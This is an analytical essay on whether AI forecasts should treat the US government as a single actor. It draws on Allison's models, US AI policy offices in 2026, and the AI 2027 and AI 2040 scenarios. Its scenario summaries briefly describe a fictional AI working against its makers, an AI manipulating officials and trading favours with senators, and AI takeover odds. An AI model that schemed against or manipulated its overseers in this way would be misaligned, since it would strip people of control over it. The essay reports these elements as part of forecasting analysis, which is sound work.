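# Treating the US government as a unitary actor in AI scenarios

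## The unitary-actor assumption and the offices that make US AI policy

Forecasts of advanced AI often rely on sentences like "The White House decides to test the most powerful AI models before companies release them." Such sentences treat the US government as a *unitary actor*, a single agent with one will and one set of goals and beliefs. Political scientists have argued about that assumption since the 1960s, mostly in relation to war and nuclear crises. It matters for AI because many forecasts depend on what the government does at a particular moment, such as whether it signs a treaty with China, and an error about its behaviour carries through the rest of the forecast.

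The United States has come close to making the decision in the sentence about testing, through an order that relies on several offices. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave three department heads 60 days to set up the scheme: the Treasury secretary; the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary), acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Homeland Security secretary, acting through the civilian cybersecurity agency. The three had to consult the White House chief of staff through the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, and the Commerce secretary through the head of the national standards institute, NIST. After more consultation, the NSA director decides which models are capable enough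 at hacking to fall under the scheme.

Even then, companies can decline to take part, because the framework is voluntary. It offers the government access to a model for at most 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. The order also expressly excludes any mandatory licence. In law, it was an instruction to three departments to produce something jointly, followed by a request to private firms, though a forecaster might write it as one decision.

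### Narrative scenarios and the rational actor model

A *narrative scenario* is a story, with dates, of how AI and the world's response to it might unfold, written to forecast or to test a plan. A prominent example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional company called OpenBrain through the arrival of superhuman AI. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which players act out the parties to a crisis) and on comments from more than 100 people, and its stated goal is predictive accuracy.

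In Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*, bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the Pentagon's adoption of OpenBrain's AI in late 2026. But there is no such friction at the decisive moment of one of the two endings, when China offers large concessions for a treaty to pause AI development and most of the American public favours talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why anyone would stop while winning. "He nods. The race continues." No cabinet secretary, member of Congress or judge appears in the scene.

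The political scientist Graham Allison, writing about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, gave this way of explaining governments its standard form and called it the *rational actor model*, or Model I. It explains a government's action as the choice that best serves the nation's goals. The explanation has four parts. The goals are a ranking of outcomes, which the analyst can express as numbers. The options are the courses of action open to the government. Each option has consequences, some more probable than others. The choice is the option *a* with the highest expected value, which is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of p(*o* given *a*) × value(*o*).

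To illustrate the procedure with invented numbers, suppose Washington values keeping a safe lead over China at 100, losing the lead at 40, and losing control of the AI at 0. A pause carries no risk of losing control but has only a 30% chance of preserving the lead, so it is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58. If control holds, racing has a 90% chance of preserving the lead and is worth 94. Control fails with probability *x*, so racing is worth 94 × (1 − *x*) overall. If Washington puts *x* at 10%, racing is worth about 85 and Washington keeps racing. If it puts *x* above about 38%, it pauses.

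Model I appeals to forecasters because it reduces American politics to one unknown. Anyone who can guess when the evidence of danger will push *x* past 38% can date the pause without knowing about budgets, statutes or personalities. The method also works for foreign governments whose inner workings outsiders cannot see, and it suits tabletop exercises, where one player can speak for a whole country. But *x* has to be somebody's belief. If one official with a say in the matter puts it at 50% and another at 5%, Model I gives no answer until the analyst decides whose estimate to use. Allison also proposed two alternatives, the organizational process model and the bureaucratic politics model, which drop the single decision-maker.

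### Unitary executive theory, and acting wisely

*Unitary executive theory* has a similar name but is a doctrine of constitutional law. Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in a president, and adherents conclude that the president may direct and dismiss anyone who exercises that power. The doctrine concerns who has the right to command, whereas the unitary-actor assumption concerns how a government behaves, so either can hold without the other. A president with complete legal authority over the Commerce Department might still get slow or partial compliance from it, while half a dozen officials whom nobody can dismiss might agree on a policy and carry it out together. The doctrine also applies only to the executive branch, not to Congress, the courts or the states.

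Within the executive branch, Congress often gives a power by statute to a named secretary rather than to the president, and Executive Order 14409 has the usual clause leaving such authority intact. Lawyers disagree over whether the president may then make the secretary's decision or may only replace the secretary.

The assumption also does not imply that a government acts wisely. In Model I, a choice is "rational" if it follows from the government's goals and beliefs, even if those are bad. The president who nods in *AI 2027* is about as unitary as an actor can be, and in that ending the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Foolish American decisions are therefore not evidence against the assumption, but decisions in which one office undid another's work would be.

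### Who holds which lever

People outside fiction also address the government as one agent. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A month later the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, worked out what preparing for that would involve. Its 23 recommendations name more than a dozen federal bodies, including the export-control bureau at Commerce and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One recommendation is that the White House give the agencies clear roles in AI policy.

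As of late 2026, the main offices have the following powers. The month listed after each name is the latest in which news reports show that person in the post.

| Office | Holder | Lever in legal terms | Usable without another office's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| President and White House staff | Donald Trump; chief of staff Susie Wiles (October) | Executive orders and instructions to departments, under the Constitution or a statute; appointment and dismissal of officials; veto | Yes, within existing law. New money or powers need Congress; senior appointments need the Senate |
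| National Security Council | Marco Rubio, acting national security adviser from May 2025 | Advice and coordination under a 1947 statute | No. The president or a department must issue the decision |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Michael Kratsios (October) | Advice to the president under a 1976 statute | No |
| National Cyber Director | Sean Cairncross (October) | Advice on cyber policy and review of agencies' cyber budgets under a 2021 statute | No |
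| Commerce | Howard Lutnick (October) | Licence requirements for exports of chips, software and technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018; tests of AI models | Export controls: largely yes, though other departments review licence applications. Tests: the developer must agree |
| Pentagon | Pete Hegseth (June) | Contracts; exclusion of a supplier from defence systems as a supply-chain risk | Yes, with money that Congress has appropriated |
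| Intelligence agencies | Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence (October) | Collection of foreign intelligence; the NSA director's designation of "covered frontier models" | The NSA director decides after consultation. Access to a model needs the developer's agreement |
| Treasury | Scott Bessent (October) | Sanctions under a 1977 emergency-powers statute; chair of the committee that reviews foreign investment | Sanctions: yes, once the president has declared an emergency. Only the president can block an investment |
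| Congress | 119th Congress, until January 2027 | Statutes, appropriations, subpoenas, Senate confirmation | It can refuse money alone. A statute needs the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses |
| Federal courts | Judges with life tenure | Orders that halt or set aside unlawful government action | Yes, but only after someone with standing sues |
| States | Governors, legislatures, attorneys general | State statutes and lawsuits | Yes, unless federal law overrides them |

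The policy offices closest to the president mostly give advice and convene meetings, while the departments hold the powers that bind companies. So "the White House decides" usually means, in legal terms, that a department head signs a document.

Commerce has the strongest power of this kind because it can act quickly and needs few other signatures. In June 2026 Lutnick sent a letter imposing export controls on the AI company Anthropic. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, the letter effectively created a licensing regime that could eventually reach other laboratories. Trump's order had disclaimed mandatory licensing that same month. The letter does not legally conflict with the order, because the disclaimer covers only the order's testing section, but a forecaster who had read only the order would have failed to predict the letter. Commerce can also write general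 rules quickly. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes an interim final rule of November 2026, a type of regulation that an agency can put into effect before addressing public comments.

The Pentagon influences AI companies mainly through its spending. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, counted AI contracts at 28 of 441 federal agencies. They put the Pentagon's share at $90 billion, against $197 million for Commerce, the largest of the other departments they list. The $90 billion must be mostly the potential value of contracts, because all agencies together had legally committed only $7.2 billion, while the potential value of all awards was $91.8 billion. Even so, no other agency is nearly as large a customer. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their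 systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a harsher tool that lets a president make companies fill government orders ahead of others. Its main powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

Because authority over AI policy is spread so widely, presidents appoint coordinators. David Sacks, an investor, was a chief architect of Trump's AI policy until he stepped back from daily work in early 2026. Axios found that by June influence had passed to a looser group around Lutnick, Bessent and Wiles. In October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and put Clayton in charge. The Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) that the task force answers to Trump and Wiles and that its members include the chairman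 of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter 2026) also lists Bessent and Vice President JD Vance.

DiMolfetta (2026) observed in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the appointment put a spy chief at the head of discussions on domestic technology and economic policy. Clayton's statutory powers concern the intelligence agencies, so Clayton has only the authority over Commerce or Treasury that Trump chooses to delegate. The Chief AI Officers Council, an older body of officials from across the agencies, is similarly limited. Denford and colleagues note that it influences how agencies coordinate but does not itself carry out policy.

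### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The small Commerce Department centre that tests the most capable AI models has had three names. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Carvao (2025) saw this as a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Within two weeks CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

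CAISSI has modest powers. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP wants Congress to give it at least $84 million. It also has no permanent head. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported in July that NIST director Arvind Raman would be acting head after Fall resigned.

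Even the centre's reporting line is complicated. It is formally part of Commerce, but in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. By November, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press.

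In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorize its funding, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, the executive branch can rename or reorganize the centre with no vote in Congress, and has already renamed it twice.

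## How AI scenarios depict decisions in Washington

The best-known scenarios of how the US government will respond to very capable AI come from two former OpenAI researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo. Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) includes a chapter called "The Project", in which the government takes charge of building superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything). Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and a second long scenario in July 2026. Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

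Kokotajlo's two scenarios, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, have different purposes. Eli Lifland, who worked on both, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted *AI 2027* to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. They first wrote the ending in which AI kills almost everyone, because that seemed most plausible, and then wrote a second ending from the same starting point in which humans keep control. The team recommends neither ending as policy. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes what the team thinks governments should do, so a wise president in that scenario is part of the advice, not part of a forecast like the president in *AI 2027*.

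In the forecast, OpenBrain uses each generation of its AI, from Agent-1 to Agent-5, to build the next. A Chinese company, DeepCent, follows a few months behind. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks evidence that Agent-4 is working against its makers, and the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, depending on whether Agent-4 stays in use.

The table lists the main government decisions in the story, then those in "The Project" and in Plan A, the course the 2040 scenario recommends. The Plan A rows are based on Hamamoto's chapter-by-chapter summary in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026).

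| When in the story | Proposal | Who decides | Who objects | What becomes of the objection | Time from decision to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Hire OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research | Pentagon: yes | Nobody | – | Slow, with no figure |
| February 2027 | Nationalize OpenBrain | President: no | Cabinet officials; advisers from the tech industry | It prevails, and OpenBrain gets stricter security terms instead | Too late to stop a theft that month |
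| July 2027 | Regulate OpenBrain to slow it down | President: no | OpenBrain | It prevails | – |
| August 2027 | Tighten chip exports, cut OpenBrain's internet links, wiretap its staff | White House: yes | Nobody | – | Within the month |
| October 2027 | Put officials into OpenBrain's management | White House: yes | Congress, where many members want AI stopped, sends subpoenas | The subpoenas lead to nothing | Within the month |
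| October 2027 | Replace OpenBrain's chief executive | White House: no | OpenBrain's employees | It prevails | – |
| Race ending, October 2027 | Keep using Agent-4 | Joint committee: yes, 6–4 | Safety researchers and four members | They lose the vote | At once |
| Race ending, November 2027 | Accept China's offer of a pause | President: no | OpenBrain's leaders | It prevails | – |
| Race ending, 2028 | Take humans out of the loop in military systems | Military leaders: yes | The same leaders have misgivings | They put the misgivings aside | Within the year |
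| Slowdown ending, October 2027 | Slow down and reassess | Joint committee: yes, 6–4 | Members who want to go faster | Agent-4 keeps running, under restrictions, until more evidence arrives | Restrictions at once, shutdown within weeks |
| Slowdown ending, November 2027 | Move rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain | President: yes | The rivals' leaders | Places in the merged project win them over | Within the month |
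| Slowdown ending, February 2028 | Out-build China instead of making a deal | President: yes | Nobody | – | Building starts at once |
| Slowdown ending, March 2028 | Let only the administration get political advice from the AI | Joint committee: no | Members who back other candidates | It prevails, and both major parties get equal access | – |
| Slowdown ending, July 2028 | Sign a treaty with China | White House: yes | Nobody | – | Several months to replace the chips |
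| "The Project", 2026–2028 | Start a government-led superintelligence programme | The national-security agencies, as a group: yes | Nobody in particular | – | Under way by 2028 |
| Plan A, 2027 | Pass an AI Transparency Act | Congress: yes | – | – | Changes little |
| Plan A, 2029 | Agree a verified slowdown with China | President: yes | Each government distrusts the other | Inspections take the place of trust | Within the year |

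### Who decides

The president or the White House decides nine of the fourteen matters from *AI 2027*, a joint committee of officials and company leaders decides three, and the Pentagon or its commanders decide two. Congress, the courts and the states decide none. *AI 2027* explains in a footnote that OpenBrain worries only about the executive branch because Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to stop the company. Congress is also absent from the list of outsiders who know what Agent-2 can do in January 2027, which consists of 50 officials: 15 from the White House, ten each from the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the civilian cybersecurity agency, and five from the AI Safety Institute.

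Most of the government's power over OpenBrain comes from a single contract. The Pentagon signs it in 2026 under a special authority that avoids many of the usual procurement rules, although AI 2027 is "not at all confident" that the money would flow this way. In February 2027 the president adds security requirements to the contract. By May it requires everyone working on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months, and in October the White House expands it to create the joint committee, the Oversight Committee. The slow procurement of 2026 therefore later gives the White House its main tool. But changing a contract normally requires the other party's agreement, and OpenBrain agrees each time.

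The Oversight Committee is the best evidence against reading *AI 2027* as a story about one decision-maker. It votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so the outcome changes from extinction to survival if two members switch sides. *AI 2027* attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears, and the president does not settle the matter. In the slowdown ending, the committee later grows to 5–10 technology executives and 5–10 officials, including the president. Changing the rules that govern the AI then requires the whole committee's approval, so the president can no longer do it alone, at least on paper.

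Even so, the committee's debate differs greatly from the bargaining between departments that Allison described. Its members split over whether they fear the AI or China more. No official argues for the Pentagon against Commerce, or for either department against the White House, and the scenario leaves out how the government's representatives voted.

Aschenbrenner's "The Project" has no identifiable decision-maker. AI keeps astonishing people, and around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington turns sombre. Officials at the Pentagon and in closed congressional briefings start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AI. Scientists, company heads and officials come to agree that it does, and by 2028 at the latest the national-security agencies are in charge. Aschenbrenner's precedent is early 2020, when governments that had paid little attention to Covid shut down their economies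 within weeks.

Aschenbrenner thinks formal nationalization might not be necessary, because the companies could join more or less voluntarily, on terms like those that Boeing and Lockheed Martin have with the Pentagon. He expects Congress to be involved, partly because the programme would cost trillions of dollars, but he leaves aside the organizational details, which would include any disagreement between agencies over who should run the programme. His essay therefore assumes more unity than *AI 2027*, in which the cabinet discusses nationalization and the president rejects it.

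### Whose objections succeed

Disagreement changes quite a few outcomes in *AI 2027*. Ten of the fourteen proposals meet resistance, and in six of those cases the objectors get all or part of what they want. (The count treats whoever opposes a proposal as the objector, even if that means defending the status quo.)

The AI industry accounts for four of the six successes, and members of the Oversight Committee account for the other two. In February 2027 a staffer writes the president a memo with options that run from business as usual to full nationalization, and the president defers to advisers from the tech industry, who argue that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". In July, OpenBrain's rivals ask for regulation to slow it down, but fail because OpenBrain already has the president's support. In October the White House wants a chief executive it trusts at OpenBrain,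 but backs off after intense protests by the company's employees. In the race ending, OpenBrain's leaders talk the president out of a pause with China.

Other parts of the government have much less influence. Cabinet officials get the decision they want on nationalization, but the president is following the tech advisers. In October 2027 Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and safety researchers, and many legislators call stopping AI their top priority. The subpoenas do not come up again in either ending. In the slowdown ending Congress passes some Covid-style payments for displaced workers. During the 2028 campaign the opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI. The vice president replies that Congress would be much too slow, which satisfies most of the public.

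In one passage, Congress and the courts do restrain the executive. In March 2028 the committee has to decide who may use its AI, by then the best campaign adviser in the world. Some members want to reserve it for the sitting government. The committee gives both major parties the same access, partly because it expects Congress, the courts and the public to react badly to anything else, and partly because a member might leak. No judge or legislator has to act, because the members anticipate the reaction. Political scientists count this as real influence, but readers can easily miss it in a story because nothing visible happens.

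In *AI 2027*, the president does not resolve every dispute, and some disputes make a difference. Companies and their employees can block the White House, but departments, Congress, courts and states almost never do.

### How quickly orders take effect

In AI 2027, a delay inside the government does serious damage only once, when the security terms that the president adds in February 2027 come too late to stop China from stealing Agent-2. After that, orders take effect within weeks. Security clearances arrive fast enough for most of OpenBrain's staff. In August, the White House wiretaps the company's employees, with no mention of a judge or warrant, and catches the last Chinese spy.

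The seizure of computing power depends most on speed. In August 2027 the White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take the data centres of OpenBrain's rivals and give them to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power would rise from 20% to 50%, or from twice DeepCent's share to five times. AI 2027 concedes in a footnote that if the rivals' chief executives resisted, the result would be "a huge political and legal nightmare".

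In the slowdown ending, the president uses the act in November 2027 to close the advanced AI projects of OpenBrain's five largest rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The president negotiates with the rivals' leaders, who accept token payments and positions in the merged project, and nobody resists. The courts would have to decide whether the act allows this, but nobody brings a case. Much of the ending depends on this cooperation. OpenBrain has lost its lead over DeepCent by December, and it regains the lead by February because of its larger share of computing power. If two or three of the five companies had sued, OpenBrain might not have regained it.

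In AI 2027, OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of progress in AI algorithms every week by September 2027. Trump's order of June 2026 allowed 60 days to set up its testing scheme. At OpenBrain's pace, that would be enough time for more than eight years' worth of progress. A forecaster who correctly predicts the president's decision but misjudges by two months how long it takes to carry out could still get the outcome wrong.

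From December 2027, the influence of AI explains the lack of friction within the plot. In the race ending, Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials within a few months, trades favours with senators and helps OpenBrain get through the bureaucracy. In the slowdown ending, AI advisers run much of the economic transition. Readers may reasonably doubt that AI would be so persuasive, but that doubt concerns AI rather than American government. The decisions before December 2027, which humans still make largely by themselves, are therefore the better test of how AI 2027 depicts Washington. On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo defended the narrow focus in general terms, saying that AI becomes so important that it steamrolls everything else.

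### Making a deal with China

Neither ending of *AI 2027* has an early agreement with China. American diplomats study an arms-control treaty in August 2027, but officials prefer to extend the country's lead, and Chinese overtures fail. In the slowdown ending, the diplomats return to the question in December and consider doing nothing, going to war, pausing AI development, merging the two countries' research, and founding an international regulator. The governments do nothing because neither wants to look as if it is giving in. In February 2028 the president consults advisers and the Oversight Committee and chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose". Five months later the two countries' AIs negotiate a treaty, which both governments accept without the Senate playing any part.

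Plan A reaches an agreement sooner and more deliberately. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write both scenarios, outlined it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. A series of "Mythos moments", a reference to a powerful Anthropic model, convinces the US government that events are getting out of control. Analysts keep insisting that if the United States slows down alone, China will pull ahead. So a "hypothetical wise statesman president" proposes joint regulation to China, and China agrees.

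Hamamoto has Congress pass a transparency law in 2027 that does not fundamentally change the situation. In 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election, and the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. In 2029 the president declares that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end". Owners of large data centres and their suppliers, including chipmakers, then publish their major purchases and sales. The two countries send inspectors to each other's sites and pause the training of new models, while existing ones keep running. By the end of the year each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power, and most of the world has joined them.

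The scenario also sketches four other courses for 2029, and all five begin with a presidential statement. In Plan B the president announces an American-led coalition and sabotages China's AI programme. In Plan C the president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to companies and foreign governments. In Plan D the president promises light regulation, and the companies race. In Plan S a new president calls for nobody to build superintelligence, and China agrees to a moratorium.

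Much depends on this opening choice, as Plans A, B and C show. In Plan C the deal with China collapses because the United States will not let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Plan B also rules out foreign inspectors, but in Plan A the United States admits them during the first year. Some part of the government presumably has strong reasons to keep them out, such as protecting military secrets, and those reasons would be the same under all three plans. In Hamamoto's account "the US" as a whole refuses, so the refusal disappears once the president wants a deal. Plan C also repeats a pattern from the earlier forecast. The leading company reluctantly pauses AI-driven AI research, which resumes after the companies tell the president that they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety and still comfortably outpace China.

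The team does consider how a government might mishandle its own policy. It warns that officials could easily distort Plan B into sabotage with no slowdown, and it says Plan S is simpler and therefore harder for well-meaning but inexpert regulators to botch. In Plan A, inspectors fail to trace about 1% of sales of computing power, mostly because of smugglers and poor records, though they later find half of the missing computing power with satellite images. In August 2026 the team proposed starting with domestic regulation and expanding it into an international agreement. A summary for policymakers the next month called for more AI expertise in government and better enforcement of existing export controls. These proposals would require much more from Congress and the departments than the story's 2029 chapter does.

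### The odds that the team gives

*AI 2027* includes ranges for its technical forecasts. For example, AI might go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything up to five times faster or slower than in the story. It gives no odds for the committee's vote or the president's choices.

The 2040 scenario includes odds for what Washington will do. Five of its six authors estimated how likely each course of action is, and Lifland separately estimated how well each would turn out if the United States tried it from early 2029. Hamamoto reports the following figures, in which C+ is a version of Plan C with domestic regulation and "takeover" means that AI with the wrong goals seizes control.

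| Plan | What the United States does | Chance that it happens (range across five authors) | Chance of avoiding takeover, if tried (Lifland) | Chance of a great future, if tried (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B | Sabotages China's programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
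| C | Leaves the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D | Lets the companies race | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact estimates, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. All five authors consider Plan D the most likely course: Thomas Larsen, who led the project, puts it at 50%, Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean at 30%, Ryan Greenblatt at 28% and Lifland at 25%. The estimated chance of avoiding takeover is 72% under Plan A but 25% under Plan D, so moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the overall chance by nearly five points.

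The odds represent government more carefully than a single storyline does, because they reflect uncertainty about what Washington will choose. But they still treat Washington as one actor choosing from a few options. If Commerce tightened its rules on AI companies while the Pentagon paid the same companies to go faster, the result would fit none of the five rows well. The "other" category could hold such mixtures, but it also includes Plan S.

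Plan A must also last. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the team itself estimates about a 48% chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that a stress test cannot just stipulate the political change it needs. Multiplying the team's figures gives a rough chance of 2% to 8% that Plan A happens and then survives its first decade in working order. That decade would include presidential elections in 2032 and 2036. Alexander considers a breakdown of the deal the biggest risk and cites two arms control precedents: the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which held for decades, and the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years before Trump, who had not negotiated it, took the United States out.

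## The case against a single decision-maker

Scholars of bureaucracy would expect a president's own departments to cause far more trouble than they do in *AI 2027* or *AI 2040*. Graham Allison made the classic argument in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), where he wrote that policy comes from "a conglomerate of large organizations and political actors" and not from one rational agent. He published a shorter version as a journal article in 1969 and followed it with a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971.

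Allison compares foreign policy to a chess game on a screen that does not show who is moving the pieces. A viewer assumes at first that one player is trying to win. After several games, the viewer might notice a rook and a bishop repeating the same attack whatever the opponent does, and suspect that separate organizations are moving their own pieces by routine. Allison calls this the organizational process model, or Model II. Or a rook's move might lose its side a knight for no gain, but leave that rook as the king's main guard. That would suggest that several players share the pieces and bargain over each move, as in his bureaucratic politics model, or Model III.

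Allison applied both to the Cuban missile crisis. On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy gathered about 15 advisers, known as the ExCom, who considered doing nothing, diplomacy, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike and a naval blockade. Kennedy announced a blockade on 22 October, and six days later Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Under Model I, the blockade was a sensible middle course, firm enough to be taken seriously while leaving Khrushchev room to retreat. Allison considered the crisis an unusually favourable case for Model I, because a small group made the decision under threat of nuclear war. If routines and bargaining mattered even there, they probably matter more in everyday policy.

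### The organizational process model

Model II starts from the division of labour. No leader can attend to everything, so governments split large problems into parts and give each part to a department. To do its job, a department needs some freedom to decide what to pay attention to and how to respond. Recruitment, promotion and allies in Congress then give it priorities of its own. Kennedy's first budget, for instance, raised Air Force spending by about 4% but cut the Air Force's share of military spending. The Air Force protested, which puzzled civilians in the Pentagon, but protecting that share was one of its unwritten goals.

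Large organizations also depend on standard procedures. A football team couldn't coordinate if all eleven players did whatever seemed best to them, so the quarterback calls a play they have rehearsed. Similarly, a president can choose among the operations an organization has prepared but can seldom get a new one within days. In 1914 Tsar Nicholas II could mobilize the whole Russian army or none of it, because the army had no plan for mobilizing part of it.

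These procedures change slowly, and sharp changes usually follow a disaster. Leaders can interrupt an organization's work, but Allison thinks they cannot steer it continuously. Franklin Roosevelt complained that changing anything in the Navy was "like punching a feather bed", because the bed always returned to its old shape.

Model II predicts that an organization will do tomorrow roughly what it is doing today. Allison's best example is Pearl Harbor. By 7 December 1941 the commander of the Pacific Fleet had received a war warning, reports that Japanese embassies were destroying their codes, and word that the local Japanese consul was burning papers. An analyst who knew this and assumed a rational actor would have predicted that the fleet had left the harbour, that planes were patrolling, that the emergency warning centre was staffed and that the Army had been told. All four predictions would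 have been wrong, because the Navy did the same on 7 December as on 6 December.

A more detailed forecast requires knowing which organizations would carry out a decision, what they have rehearsed, what their budgets and promotions reward, and whether the new task conflicts with their existing goals. Some of this is public for AI policy. CAISI, for example, tests models by agreement with their developers. If a president ordered it to inspect data centres without notice, a forecaster using Model II would expect a long delay, with more voluntary tests in the meantime.

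Allison treats such expectations as tendencies that hold "other things being equal". He also thinks projects that require several organizations to coordinate very precisely are unlikely to succeed. That is a serious problem for plans like the verified slowdown in *AI 2040*, which needs diplomats, inspectors, intelligence agencies and chip experts to start work within the same year.

### Spy planes, bombers and a blockade

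Organizational routines affected when Kennedy learned of the missiles, what options he had and how the Navy carried out his choice.

On 9 September 1962, China shot down a U-2 that the United States had lent to Taiwan. The committee in Washington that approved spy flights feared that losing another plane would cause an outcry and end the flights, so it kept them away from western Cuba, where Soviet anti-aircraft missiles were almost ready for use. On 12 September, a CIA agent in Cuba saw the back of a large missile. The agent's report took nine days to reach headquarters, which was normal for such messages, and arrived two days after the intelligence chiefs concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba.

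By 4 October the committee had enough evidence to order a flight over western Cuba, but the flight didn't take place until ten days later. The Defense Department wanted an Air Force officer in uniform to fly the plane, because the Soviets might shoot it down. The CIA replied that intelligence was its job and that its own U-2s were better at evading missiles. The State Department wanted a less risky option, such as drones. After five days the Air Force won the mission, and after a second dispute its pilots trained to fly the CIA's planes. Allison considers this delay almost inevitable, since the Air Force and the CIA both had a claim to the job and were also fighting for control of future flights.

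Later in the same paper, however, Allison attributes the ten-day delay to officials' reluctance to risk a plane. He does not say how much of the delay each cause explains, so the episode is good evidence that the government was divided but weaker evidence for Model II in particular.

The air-strike plan is a clearer case. Kennedy and most of the ExCom at first preferred a "surgical" strike on the missile sites alone, and they left the details to the Air Force. It planned as many as 500 flights against missile sites, storage depots, airports and the artillery facing the American naval base at Guantánamo, which bewildered ExCom members. The Air Force had ruled out a small strike without studying it, because it considered the missiles "mobile" and thought they might have moved. In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts found that moving one took six days, and the small strike went back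 on the list of options. But by then Kennedy had chosen the blockade, partly because a general had told him he could not guarantee that a surgical strike would be more than 90% effective. Without disobeying anyone, the Air Force had responded to a request for a small attack by planning the kind of large attack it already knew how to plan.

Allison's account of the blockade suggests that the Navy disobeyed Kennedy. The Navy planned to stop ships about 500 miles from Cuba. On 23 October the British ambassador suggested a line closer to the island, to give Khrushchev more time to think. According to published accounts, Kennedy agreed and overruled the Navy's protests. Allison doubts that the Navy moved the line. The Navy boarded its first ship, the *Marcula*, on 26 October at a point 180 miles northeast of Nassau, and Allison calculates that the destroyer must have come from the original line.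 A Soviet tanker that reached Havana the same day must have crossed that line before the Navy's first official contact with a Soviet ship.

This is weak evidence, and Allison admits that any alternative to the official story is partly speculative. The destroyer had been following the *Marcula* since the previous evening, so the place where it boarded the ship does not show where the rest of the line was. Allison also suggests that Kennedy may have let some ships through because the Navy resisted his order, but Kennedy might have done that anyway to give Khrushchev time.

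### The bureaucratic politics model

Model II still allows for a united group of leaders at the top, but Model III does not. Its players are people in particular jobs: the president and department heads, their staffs, and the lower officials who draft most proposals. Members of Congress, journalists and interest groups join in on some issues. Each player cares about several things, including the national interest as they see it, the health of a department, favourite programmes and their own career.

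An official's power depends on three things: advantages such as legal authority, expertise or the president's trust; the skill and will to use them; and other officials' opinion of both. Losing a fight damages an official's reputation, so officials choose their fights carefully. Once they join one, they have reason to sound more certain than they are, because someone who admits to being only 51% sure tends to lose to colleagues who express no doubts.

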